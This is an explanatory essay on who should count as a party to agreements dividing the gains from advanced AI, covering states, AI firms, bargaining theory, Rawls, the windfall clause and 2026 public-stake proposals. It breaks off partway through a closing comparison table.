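# Who counts as a party to a settlement over the gains from advanced AI

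## What a settlement over AI gains is, and what it means to be a party to one

A settlement over the gains from advanced AI is one or more agreements that set who receives what from the wealth AI produces, and on what conditions. It could be a treaty between governments, or a contract in which a company promises part of its profits to a public fund. No general settlement exists yet. The idea attracts people because AI may create enough new wealth for an agreement to leave everyone better off. But somebody has to decide who counts as "everyone", since two actors can sign an agreement that benefits them both at the expense of a third they didn't consult.

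In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court considered deals in which the owner of a drug patent pays a maker of generic drugs to stop challenging the patent and stay out of the market. In the Court's example, the patent brings in $50 million a year more than the owner would earn under competition, and has ten years left. If the challenge succeeds, the owner loses $500 million, most of which goes to consumers through lower prices. If the owner pays the challenger to drop the case, prices stay high and the two companies divide the $500 million. "The patentee and the challenger gain; the consumer loses," the Court wrote. It did not condemn every such payment, but it allowed the regulator's suit to go ahead. It also noted that the companies could have settled by letting the generic drug onto the market before the patent expired, which would have helped consumers too.

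### Why abundance should make agreement easier

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could leave much less reason to fight over shares. He made the case in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2018), and restated it in an article with the same title (Drexler 2024). He starts with two actors and a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains the other loses. He then lets the stock grow, first by half and then a thousandfold, and assumes each actor's utility is the logarithm of what it holds. Every doubling then adds the same utility, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

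Drexler makes the comparison with diagrams. The numerical example here uses natural logarithms and starts actors A and B with half a unit each.

| Total after growth | Split | A holds (change in utility) | B holds (change in utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50/50 | 0.75 (+0.41) | 0.75 (+0.41) |
| 1.5 | 90/10 | 1.35 (+0.99) | 0.15 (−1.20) |
| 1,000 | 50/50 | 500 (+6.91) | 500 (+6.91) |
| 1,000 | 90/10 | 900 (+7.50) | 100 (+5.30) |

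If resources grow by half and A takes 90 percent of the total, B ends up far poorer than before. If they grow a thousandfold, the same split leaves B with 200 times its original holding. Taking 90 percent instead of half gives A about 0.59 (ln 1.8) more utility in both cases, because A's share is 1.8 times as large whatever the total. That extra utility is more than A's whole gain from an equal split in the first case, but less than a tenth of that gain in the second.

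That matters when trying to take a larger share is risky. Suppose an attempt to take 90 percent may provoke a conflict that leaves both actors where they began. With 1.5-fold growth, A should still try if the chance of failure is below about 59 percent. With 1,000-fold growth, A should try only if the chance is below about 8 percent, and the threshold is lower still if the conflict would destroy what the actors already have. Drexler concludes that the best course is to aim for an outcome that looks "reasonably fair to all of the other parties who are in this game."

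The argument has limits, several of which Drexler states. It assumes that actors make one large decision. Seventeen rounds of 50 percent growth would also multiply resources about a thousandfold, but actors who decided round by round would face the stronger temptation each time. Drexler also grants that a logarithmic scale does not by itself make the last doubling matter less than the first. He relies instead on how people see the choice today, when most would strive harder to double their present income than to double an enormous windfall. A desire for status may ease only partly as wealth grows, and a desire for power over others remains a problem. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that abundance changes what actors want to fight for but does not remove their fear of attack, which calls for separate measures such as verification and better defences.

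Drexler's diagrams are also limited to two actors, one per axis, described only as "individuals, corporations, or nation-states." The arithmetic is the same whichever they are. But what restrains A is the chance that B will fight back, and a third actor who cannot fight back adds nothing to that risk. Growth on this scale would let A and B be generous to such an actor while giving up little, but it would give them little selfish reason to do so. Drexler's goal is a future in which almost everyone is better off than today, but the two-actor model does not show that this would result.

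### Surplus, baseline and improvement

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) surveys the standard model of bargaining. The analyst starts from a list of negotiators, then works out which agreements are open to them, how much each negotiator would value each agreement, and what each would get if the talks failed. The payoffs from failure make up the *disagreement point*. An agreement needs every negotiator's consent, so any one of them can cause disagreement by refusing. Kıbrıs's running example is a country negotiating to join the European Union and bargaining over the tariff it will charge on imports from the Union. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country remains outside. The only negotiators are the country and the Union, so the model includes no payoff for an exporter in some other country who might lose sales when the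 tariff changes.

The *surplus* from an agreement is how much more the parties can have in total with it than without it. If two parties can produce *v* together, and would have *a* and *b* on their own, the surplus is *v − a − b*. Suppose an AI company and an electricity supplier can earn 100 together, but would earn 20 and 30 respectively on their own. The surplus is 50, and an even split leaves the company with 45 and the supplier with 55. The blog post *Why the need for a Bargaining Solution?* (2010) gives the general rule that each side gets its disagreement payoff, which is what it would have without an agreement, plus some fraction of the surplus. The supplier ends up with more here because it would have earned more on its own. The calculation does not include losses to anyone outside the pair.

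A *baseline* is the situation against which someone measures a gain or a loss. The disagreement point and the present are both possible baselines, and they can give opposite answers. Consumers in the patent example paid a high price both before and after the companies settled, so measured against the present they lost nothing. They lost only in comparison with a continued lawsuit, which might have brought the price down. Drexler compares futures with the current state of the world, while bargaining theorists usually compare agreements with the disagreement point. For AI, the two baselines could be very far apart. If the alternative to a settlement is an arms race, a government might sign terms that leave it poorer than it is today and still consider itself better off than it would have been without them.

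A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one member of a stated group better off and no member worse off. A definition can easily leave the group unclear. Drexler's calls an outcome Pareto-preferred if at least one "party" is better off and "no one" is worse off, but "no one" could mean no party or nobody on earth. The patent deal is a Pareto improvement for the two companies, but not for the companies and their customers together, at least if the baseline is continued litigation. Anyone who calls a settlement a Pareto improvement therefore needs to specify both the group and the baseline.

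*Legitimacy* is a separate quality that gives people reason to accept an agreement as binding even when they would have preferred another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* connects it with public justification, the question of whether a regime is, in the philosopher Fred D'Agostino's phrase, "legitimate and therefore worthy of loyalty." People can gain from an agreement that lacks legitimacy, for instance if their government secretly sold a valuable claim of theirs and gave them a little of the money. They can also lose under a legitimate agreement, as the losing side in a fair court case does.

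### Six roles under one word

In ordinary speech, the word "party" can refer to at least six roles: agreeing to the terms, being bound by them, receiving something, paying for it, representing others, and enforcing the deal. Treaty law separates several of these. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) distinguishes a "negotiating State," which helped to draw up and adopt the text, from a "contracting State," which has consented to be bound by it. A contracting state becomes a "party" once the treaty is in force for it. Any state that is not a party is a "third State," even if it helped write the treaty.

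The convention also treats third states' duties and rights differently. A treaty can place a duty on a third state only if that state accepts it expressly and in writing. A third state's assent to a right is presumed unless there is some sign to the contrary or the treaty provides otherwise. When a party seriously breaches a treaty, the other parties may suspend or end it in response, but a third state that merely benefits from the treaty may not.

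A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can conclude a treaty without showing proof of authority. The state cannot normally get out of the treaty later by arguing that its own law gave the signer no such power, unless the breach of that law was obvious and the rule was fundamental. The convention covers only treaties between states, so it does not apply to a contract between a government and an AI company.

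The roles in a settlement can be spread across many different groups, as an invented case shows. An AI company signs a fifty-year contract with the government of a country that has cheap hydroelectric power. The company will build data centres there and pay a tenth of its local profits into a fund, which sends every resident a yearly dividend. In return, the government freezes the company's tax rate and reserves a third of the country's electricity for it. Arbitrators abroad will settle any disputes. To free up the electricity, the country stops exporting power to its neighbour, where household bills double.

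The company and the government are *parties* in the strict sense, because the settlement needs their agreement and binds them. The residents are *beneficiaries*, because they receive a dividend whether or not they agreed to the settlement, and the government acted as their *representative*. They also live under the tax freeze, which no later parliament can lift without breaking the contract. The arbitrators only enforce the deal. The households across the border are *outsiders*. They help to pay for the settlement through their electricity bills, but they are neither parties to it nor represented by one. If the dividend stops, the company or the government can go to the arbitrators, but the residents cannot unless the contract gives them that right.

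Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, objects that philosophers who derive justice from an imagined contract also confuse the roles, treating two questions as one: "Who frames the principles?" and "For whom are the principles framed?" Since the people in the imagined contract choose principles for themselves, the principles don't serve anyone who cannot take part in the choosing. Nussbaum traces part of the problem to the idea of a bargain for mutual advantage. People who bargain for advantage want partners who can contribute, and have no reason to admit those whose needs are costly to meet. Her main examples of those left out are nonhuman animals and people with severe mental disabilities. The objection also applies to any settlement designed on the assumption that only those able to bargain can have a claim.

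Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI, including people who contributed nothing directly to making them. They distinguish this claim from a right to a say in how the technology is governed, which they think probably also exists. A settlement could honour the claim to benefit without giving people a say. It would then resemble the hydroelectric contract, with millions of beneficiaries who could not refuse the terms or defend them.

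The usual remedy is a representative, but that helps only if the representative speaks for the people concerned. Nussbaum (2005) discusses John Rawls's proposal that representatives of nations should choose the principles of international justice. She points out that many governments do not represent the interests of their people as a whole, and that some shut large groups out of political life entirely. A delegate from such a state probably does not speak for most of its people.

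### Five candidates

Five kinds of candidate party come up repeatedly, and they overlap. An engineer in Nairobi may be a Kenyan citizen, a shareholder in an AI company and a member of humanity. States can raise taxes and sign and enforce treaties. AI firms and their owners control the systems and have the first legal claim to the profits. Individuals end up richer or poorer, sometimes under terms their government accepted over their objections. Future generations will inherit whatever the settlement fixes, but nobody can consult them beforehand. Humanity as a whole has the broadest claim, if Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right that the benefits of advanced technology belong to the world, but it has no government or authorized signatory.

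## The case for states

States, unlike humanity as a whole, already have governments with the authority to sign an agreement. Nearly everyone lives under one of about two hundred governments, so that many signatures could in principle cover almost the whole world. An agreement among individuals would need some way to collect the consent of eight billion people.

States can also collect the money a settlement requires and enforce its terms. Suppose a settlement promises every adult a yearly payment from AI profits for fifty years. Someone has to collect the money from unwilling companies, and keep collecting after those companies have merged, moved or failed. Governments already do this through taxation, backed by courts and police. A company can promise to pay, but only a state can compel it to if it later refuses. A treaty also normally still binds a country after an election replaces the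 government that ratified it.

States also hold most of the world's military power. In Drexler's two-actor model, each actor holds back from grabbing more because the other might fight. A nuclear-armed state that opposes a settlement can likewise threaten everyone who supports it. The other parties therefore have a reason to seek its agreement, since the settlement might collapse without it, but this doesn't show that the state deserves a share.

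Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals for AI treaties and find three common reasons for preferring treaties to domestic law: checking compliance takes several countries because AI hardware comes from a global supply chain, the harms cross borders, and states that compete with one another may neglect safety. The point about competition probably applies to sharing gains too. A government that taxes its AI companies heavily to fund a worldwide dividend may fear that they will move to countries with lower taxes. A treaty among those countries would remove much of that fear, and only governments can make it. But Scholefield and colleagues leave global inequality out of their review because the proposals don't directly address it. The proposals were written to prevent disasters, so applying them to gains takes further argument.

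### Why Rawls started from peoples

The best-known philosophical argument for making international agreements between whole societies comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose for their own society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would have in it. He called this imagined choice the original position. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he repeated the exercise for international affairs, with the choosers representing peoples. A people is roughly a population organized under its own government. The representatives don't know the size of their people's territory or population, its strength, its natural resources or its level of economic development. Rawls thought they would accept eight principles, which include keeping treaties, honouring human rights and helping societies whose circumstances prevent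 them from having decent institutions. Another of the principles, in a 1993 version quoted in *Rawls's framework for global justice* (2011), makes peoples "equal and parties to their own agreements."

In 1993 Rawls made a modest case for starting with peoples rather than with a single choice by representatives of every human being. He saw no clear reason to prefer either starting point, but he already had a theory for a single society and could build outward from it, and peoples with governments "now exist in some form all over the world."

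The book adds a stronger argument, which concerns toleration. Rawls expected that people who chose as free and equal individuals would give everyone the rights of a citizen in a liberal democracy. Every other kind of society would then fall short, and liberal countries would have reason to press it to change. But Rawls thought that nonliberal societies deserve toleration if they respect basic human rights, consult their members in some organized way and don't attack others. In his view, a theory that begins with individuals assumes that such societies are unacceptable.

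Rawls also argued that an asset tends to deteriorate unless a definite agent looks after it and bears the loss from neglect. He thought a people, acting through its government, should be that agent for its own territory. He did not want a world government to take over the job because, like Kant, he expected one to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

On this view, each society could decide for itself how to use its share of the gains from AI. One might pay a cash dividend and another build hospitals, and neither would need the other's approval as long as it respected human rights. Rawls's view also limits how much one society can claim from another. He thought no people would accept, as a first principle, that benefits to another people can outweigh its own hardships. His duty of assistance aims at decent institutions, not equal wealth, so it would give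 a poor but decently governed country no claim to part of a richer country's AI windfall. Cosmopolitan philosophers, who start from individuals, reject that limit.

Rawls's argument does not defend states as they are. He wrote "peoples" partly to avoid "states," which in many theories of world politics pursue power and wealth at one another's expense. A liberal people in his sense controls its government, which neither officials nor large companies have captured. Thomas Pogge, a critic and former student of Rawls, points out in *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* that Rawls grants representation only to well-ordered peoples. This excludes aggressive "outlaw states," societies burdened by unfavourable conditions and "benevolent absolutisms." An AI settlement that used the same test would leave out many of the governments that now hold seats at the United Nations.

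Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, accepts that representatives of peoples could plausibly choose rules for relations between states, but thinks they would choose different rules from Rawls's. They would want principles to govern worldwide economic institutions, because those institutions shape everyone's prospects. They would also notice that a state's population often consists of several peoples in conflict with one another. A settlement over the gains from AI would itself be a worldwide economic institution, and a government that signed it might be speaking for one group at the expense of another.

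Rawls's representatives are equals because the veil of ignorance hides how strong each people is, but diplomats bargaining over AI would know which countries have the chips and laboratories. Accepting Rawls's case for peoples as the units is therefore not enough reason to accept whatever terms their governments agree on.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Most writing on how to spread the gains from AI between countries uses the term "benefit sharing." *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits, and sorts the options by what is shared. A summary with the same title, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, compares the options' advantages and drawbacks.

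| What is shared | Examples | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | Computing power, data, training for engineers | More countries can build their own AI | May spread dangerous capabilities and slow progress at the frontier |
| Access to finished systems | Lower prices in poorer countries, open models, export finance | Relatively easy to arrange | Needs safeguards against misuse |
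| Money | Part of company profits or tax revenue, or a global fund that owns shares in AI companies | Recipients can use it flexibly | Hard to set up, and may give recipients no part in developing AI |

Dennis and colleagues also find three motives for sharing the gains. Some people want faster economic growth in low- and middle-income countries. Others want those countries to control their own technology, so that they don't depend on systems built in a few places. The countries that host the leading AI companies (mainly the United States and China in early 2025) may also have strategic reasons to share, such as gaining allies, export markets or other countries' cooperation on safety.

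The motive for sharing benefits affects who becomes a party. If an AI company cuts its prices in Kenya because it wants to help, it doesn't need the Kenyan government's agreement, and Kenyans are only beneficiaries. If the United States offers Kenya cheap computing power in return for enforcing controls on the resale of chips, it needs Kenya's consent, and Kenya becomes a party because it can refuse. Poorer states may therefore get more of a say from a self-interested donor than from a generous one. They also run a greater risk. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their interests, and Clare and colleagues add that recipients may come to depend on what they receive.

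Some advocates of strategic benefit sharing distinguish it from sharing power. By their definition, a country shares benefits when its gift leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, as a grant or monitored access to an AI model usually would. It shares power when the gift changes that balance, for example by giving the recipient a vote on how the most advanced systems are developed and used. The distinction is blurry, because a large enough irrevocable payment also makes the recipient more powerful.

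The distinction between being paid and having a say matters most when a state is asked to give up something it could not easily rebuild. Suppose the United States wanted China to stop developing its most advanced AI systems and offered a yearly payment in return. After a few years China would have fallen far behind, and the United States could stop paying. A real say over American systems would protect China better, though the United States would have to give up some of its power.

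Governments can also make such promises believable by proceeding in small reversible steps, or by placing assets with a third party who releases them only if both sides comply. These methods work while each side can punish the other, but they might stop working if one country's AI put it so far ahead that nobody could punish it. This is a serious problem for the argument from enforcement, because a state strong enough to impose a settlement on everyone else may also be strong enough to abandon it.

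### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defends letting very few states decide. It is the most detailed recent proposal for an AI treaty, though it deals with restricting AI development rather than dividing the gains. The draft treaty would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task until it can be done safely. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that researches the risk of human extinction from AI.

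The proposed treaty is meant to include as many countries as possible, but an Executive Council runs it, and the council's only initial members are the United States and China. The council sets policy and the budget, appoints the head of a technical body and approves surprise inspections. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Any training run above 10²² computing operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If Germany joined, it would be a full party with duties under the treaty, but it could not approve a large training run on its own soil.

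Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without the United States and China, since most frontier development happens there. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also expect that the two together could bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, by imposing sanctions.

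Another reason is that the council has to be able to lower the treaty's limit on training computation quickly, and extra members could make that harder. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, an AI that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 10²², and a limit set today would be about 80 times too loose (3⁴ is 81). If each member independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a change, and all must accept, the change passes 81 percent of the time with two members and about 12 percent with twenty.

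The council can invite other parties to join its debates without a vote, and it can admit new members. Scher and colleagues leave the choice of new members to negotiation, in which they expect each country's bargaining strength to count. States that stay out altogether would be denied AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if used without supervision, despite the general rule that a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent.

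Taiwan fits none of these categories neatly. It produces most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it and most governments don't recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections and considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party to it. Taiwan would then have the duties of a party but no formal say, even though the agreement could hardly work without its cooperation.

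Probably less than half of this defence would hold for a settlement over gains. A ban on superintelligence fails if one capable country ignores it, so the two leaders have a strong reason to win over the rest, but a dividend to most of the world would still work if a few small countries received nothing. Speed also matters less for shares meant to last decades than for a safety limit that goes out of date in a year or two. On a council that divided money, the two members, who together govern only about a fifth of the world's people, would be deciding how much to keep for themselves.

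### Who was at the table in 2026

AI diplomacy in 2026 had two tracks, one for the two leading AI states and one for everybody. At a summit in Beijing in May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, urged both governments to limit the dialogue to technical experts sharing information about common dangers such as cyberattacks, and to leave out export controls and access to American models. Those limits would also have excluded some of the most valuable things the two countries could trade.

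The United States and China chose broader wording. After a second summit in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence." The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views, which obliges neither side to share anything. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear what would count as an incident. At a third summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before that meeting,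 the United States had tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

The wider track began in Geneva in July, when the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its mandate from the General Assembly is meant to ensure that AI governance reflects the priorities of all countries and that everyone shares in the results of AI development, according to Wang and Chen's *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026), a report in Chinese for the state news agency Xinhua. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said that AI was too consequential to be shaped by a few (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). Businesses and academics took part alongside governments. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

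Dennis and colleagues suggested this forum as a possible place to negotiate benefit sharing, and its membership suits that purpose. But it is for discussion, and the countries with the most to share can also talk to each other elsewhere. So far, neither the forum nor talks elsewhere have produced a commitment to divide AI's gains.

### Objections to relying on states

A government can sign a settlement for its people and then keep the money. Suppose a settlement awards a poor country $2 billion a year, or $100 for each of its 20 million residents, and the president diverts half of it to relatives and the army. The paying countries have kept their promise, but the residents are short $50 each. Nussbaum's complaint that many governments don't represent their people's interests applies especially when the government also receives the money.

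Defenders of states can reply that even payments that bypass the president have to be made inside the country. They need identity records and banks or phone networks, and a hostile government can block them or tax the money back. It may be better to have the government sign an agreement with conditions such as payments straight to residents, published accounts and outside audits. Rawls's version of the case allows for such conditions, because he denied that governments may treat people within their borders however they like. The reply works where a government wants the money badly enough to accept the audits. A ruler with oil revenue or a powerful ally can refuse, and the other parties must then either trust the ruler or leave the residents with nothing.

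Other people have no state to sign for them. Myanmar denies citizenship to most Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority, and hundreds of thousands of them live in camps in Bangladesh, which doesn't regard them as its citizens either. A settlement among states could partly address this by counting residents instead of citizens, so that Bangladesh received a share for everyone in the camps and had to pass it on. States could also authorize a UN agency to act for stateless people. Either method could make them beneficiaries, but they would depend on a representative they didn't choose and couldn't vote out, and the governments that appointed it might include the one that drove them from their homes.

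States without frontier AI are in a better position because they can at least refuse to sign, but whether refusing helps them depends on the consequences. If a country has a national income of 100, the leading states might offer terms that would leave it with 80 and threaten sanctions that would leave it with 60 if it refuses. It would probably sign. Its consent would be formally valid, but not good evidence that the terms were fair. Lack of expertise weakens these states' position further. Wang and Chen report that Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said at the Geneva meeting that countries of the global South generally lack the capacity to assess AI systems, audit their security and set standards.

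States can bargain for citizens who would have even less leverage alone. A farmer in Malawi has nothing to offer that an AI company would miss, but Malawi's government has a vote at the United Nations and can act together with its neighbours. Some countries without leading AI companies also control minerals, electricity or factories that the leaders need. Competition between the leaders helps too, because a government that can turn to either supplier can ask both for better terms. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, even as it opened talks with Washington. Governments would lose this advantage if the two suppliers agreed on terms between themselves, as the draft superintelligence treaty would have them do on chips.

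The last objection concerns which state has the claim. An AI company may have its headquarters in one country, run data centres in a second, buy chips from a third and train its models on text written all over the world. The headquarters country may be best placed to tax the profits, but that doesn't show that nobody else has a claim. Defenders of states can accept this objection because it supports including more states, and governments already use treaties to divide the right to tax multinational companies.

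Suppose the company makes a profit of $100 billion and its home country taxes all of it at 20 percent, collecting $20 billion. The governments could instead agree to divide the right to tax half of the profit among countries in proportion to the company's sales in each. A country with 4 percent of the sales could then tax $2 billion of profit and, at the same rate, collect $400 million. This formula gives countries a share for their customers, but not for the training text their people wrote. It also gives very little to countries too poor to buy much AI. They would need to base their claim on something other than sales and persuade richer governments to accept it.

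## The case for AI firms and their owners

The other parties to a settlement have a practical reason to seek the agreement of AI companies, which produce much of the surplus to be shared. The companies hold the models, the contracts with customers and chip makers, and the legal title to the income. If they dislike the terms, they can delay a data centre, keep a new model for their own use or do their new hiring in another country. Terms that lead them to produce less would also reduce what everyone else can share.

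Owners also have a claim based on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken in tens of billions of dollars in revenue while spending hundreds of billions of investors' money, according to Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* Suppose an investor puts $100 into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and the tenth returns $1,500, a gain of $500 overall. If a government takes half of the tenth company, the investor gets back only $750, a loss of $250. Investors who would have borne the losses alone can reasonably ask for a say before others take part of the gains.

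Companies can also act sooner than governments, and for more people. A company's directors can make a promise to the whole world at a single meeting, while a legislature needs a majority and usually spends money on its own residents.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that an AI company commit to donate part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits it could not earn without a breakthrough that transformed the economy. It would sign before any company had a serious prospect of earning so much. The amount would depend on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit within its bracket.

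In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
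| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

The company would owe just under 10 percent of its profit. Rates in the lower brackets are very low. In a world economy of about $120 trillion, roughly today's size, payments would begin once profits passed $120 billion a year, and a company earning $1.2 trillion would owe only about $11 billion. A company would keep at least half of every extra dollar, so it would never gain by earning less.

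The money would go to humanity broadly, with special attention to harms from AI such as lost jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues did not settle who would distribute it. They wanted distributors who were effective, accountable and legitimate, but who also made AI developers comfortable with signing. That last condition would give the companies some influence over who represents the beneficiaries.

Directors of an American company have to act in its interests, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars might look unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. They compare such a promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but they were reasonable pay at the time.

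A windfall promise is likewise cheap while a windfall is unlikely. Assuming a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060, and discounting future payments by 10 percent a year, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at $649 million. That was about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. (The standard formula for an endless series of payments gives nearer $1.1 billion, which is still small for a large company.)

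This argument weakens as a windfall gets closer. If a company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of owing the same sum every year, starting ten years from now, the expected cost would be about $207 billion, which its directors would find much harder to defend to shareholders. The companies most likely to earn a windfall may therefore be the least willing to sign.

Whether such a promise counts as a settlement depends on its legal form. If a company only announces it, nobody else has agreed to anything, and the company can probably withdraw. If it signs a contract with a trust that can sue for the money, there are two parties, and the trust represents the beneficiaries. Even then, the beneficiaries would have had no part in choosing the rates, would give up nothing in return, and could still vote for higher taxes on the company.

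O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a windfall clause could release a company once its taxes and donations together passed some limit. A government that had not signed the clause could then reduce the payments to the rest of the world by raising its taxes on the company. The clause is closer to an offer than to a settlement until someone who can speak for the beneficiaries accepts it and can enforce it.

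The idea has had little visible effect on what companies do. *Democratising AI* (2023) still presented the clause as a middle way, in case taxes failed to capture enough of the profits. OpenAI had something similar, a cap on its investors' returns, but dropped it in its 2025 restructuring. By 2026 the American debate had moved on to shares that companies might hand over now.

### Public stakes in American AI companies

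Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, published the text of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. Each company would pay by issuing enough new shares to give the federal government half ownership, even if its charter forbade issuing them. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days.

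Seven commissioners would vote the government's shares. The president would appoint them from lists that congressional leaders submit, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The directors the commissioners placed on company boards could put workers' welfare and public safety ahead of profit.

Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at the companies' June valuations. A yearly payout of 5 percent would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. But the fund could not sell shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley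 Socialism*, writes that technology companies typically pay out only about a tenth of that 5 percent rate because they reinvest their profits.

Brad Gerstner, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted donations instead. He encouraged founders and companies to give shares "for the direct benefit of all citizens", the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. One way to give is through Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. In July, Gerstner predicted that private donors would commit more than $100 billion to the accounts within a year (Bennett, 2026).

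Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, has since pledged 2 million of its shares, worth about $300 million, to Trump Accounts. New Treasury rules allow such gifts if they go through a charity, according to Lake's *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts* (2026). On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that one of Anthropic's founders also planned a large gift, but he didn't give a name or an amount (EconoTimes, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*, 2026). Anthropic had just raised about $93.5 billion in its first public sale of shares.

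OpenAI's own proposal, a "Public Wealth Fund," would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It appeared in April in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy paper whose ideas OpenAI calls "early and exploratory." OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out how to finance the fund. According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had elsewhere suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept every share, it would take about 28 years to own half of each company, the stake Sanders wants to take at once.

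By July the reported plan was smaller. Altman wanted each leading American AI developer to contribute 5 percent of its shares, and OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. That is about $125 per American, which would yield about $6 a year at the 5 percent payout in Sanders's bill. Quartz (2026) noted that the other companies might not agree and that the plan might need an act of Congress. In October Cameron cited a report that Altman had privately denied the plan.

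President Trump has spoken warmly of a public stake without saying how large it would be or how the government would get it. In June he told reporters that the American public could become "a partner" in the companies, and he promised that the public would become "very rich", as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans 'Very Rich'*. Asked again in October, he answered, "I might." Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who points out that the federal government has no wealth fund and that a president cannot create one by executive order.

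Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, that many people will probably need long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He wrote that the government could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, and he also mentioned investment accounts for everyone. He did not propose giving the government shares. Sanders nonetheless cites Anthropic as a supporter of public wealth funds, because the company had included them in an earlier list of policy ideas. Anthropic said in June that it was not in talks about giving the government a stake, according to The Next Web.

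| Proposal | Whose consent it needs | Who receives | Who is left out | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's 50% stake | Congress and the president, but not the companies | People in the United States | Everyone abroad, including foreign shareholders | Not law; Sanders must reintroduce it if it fails to pass by early January |
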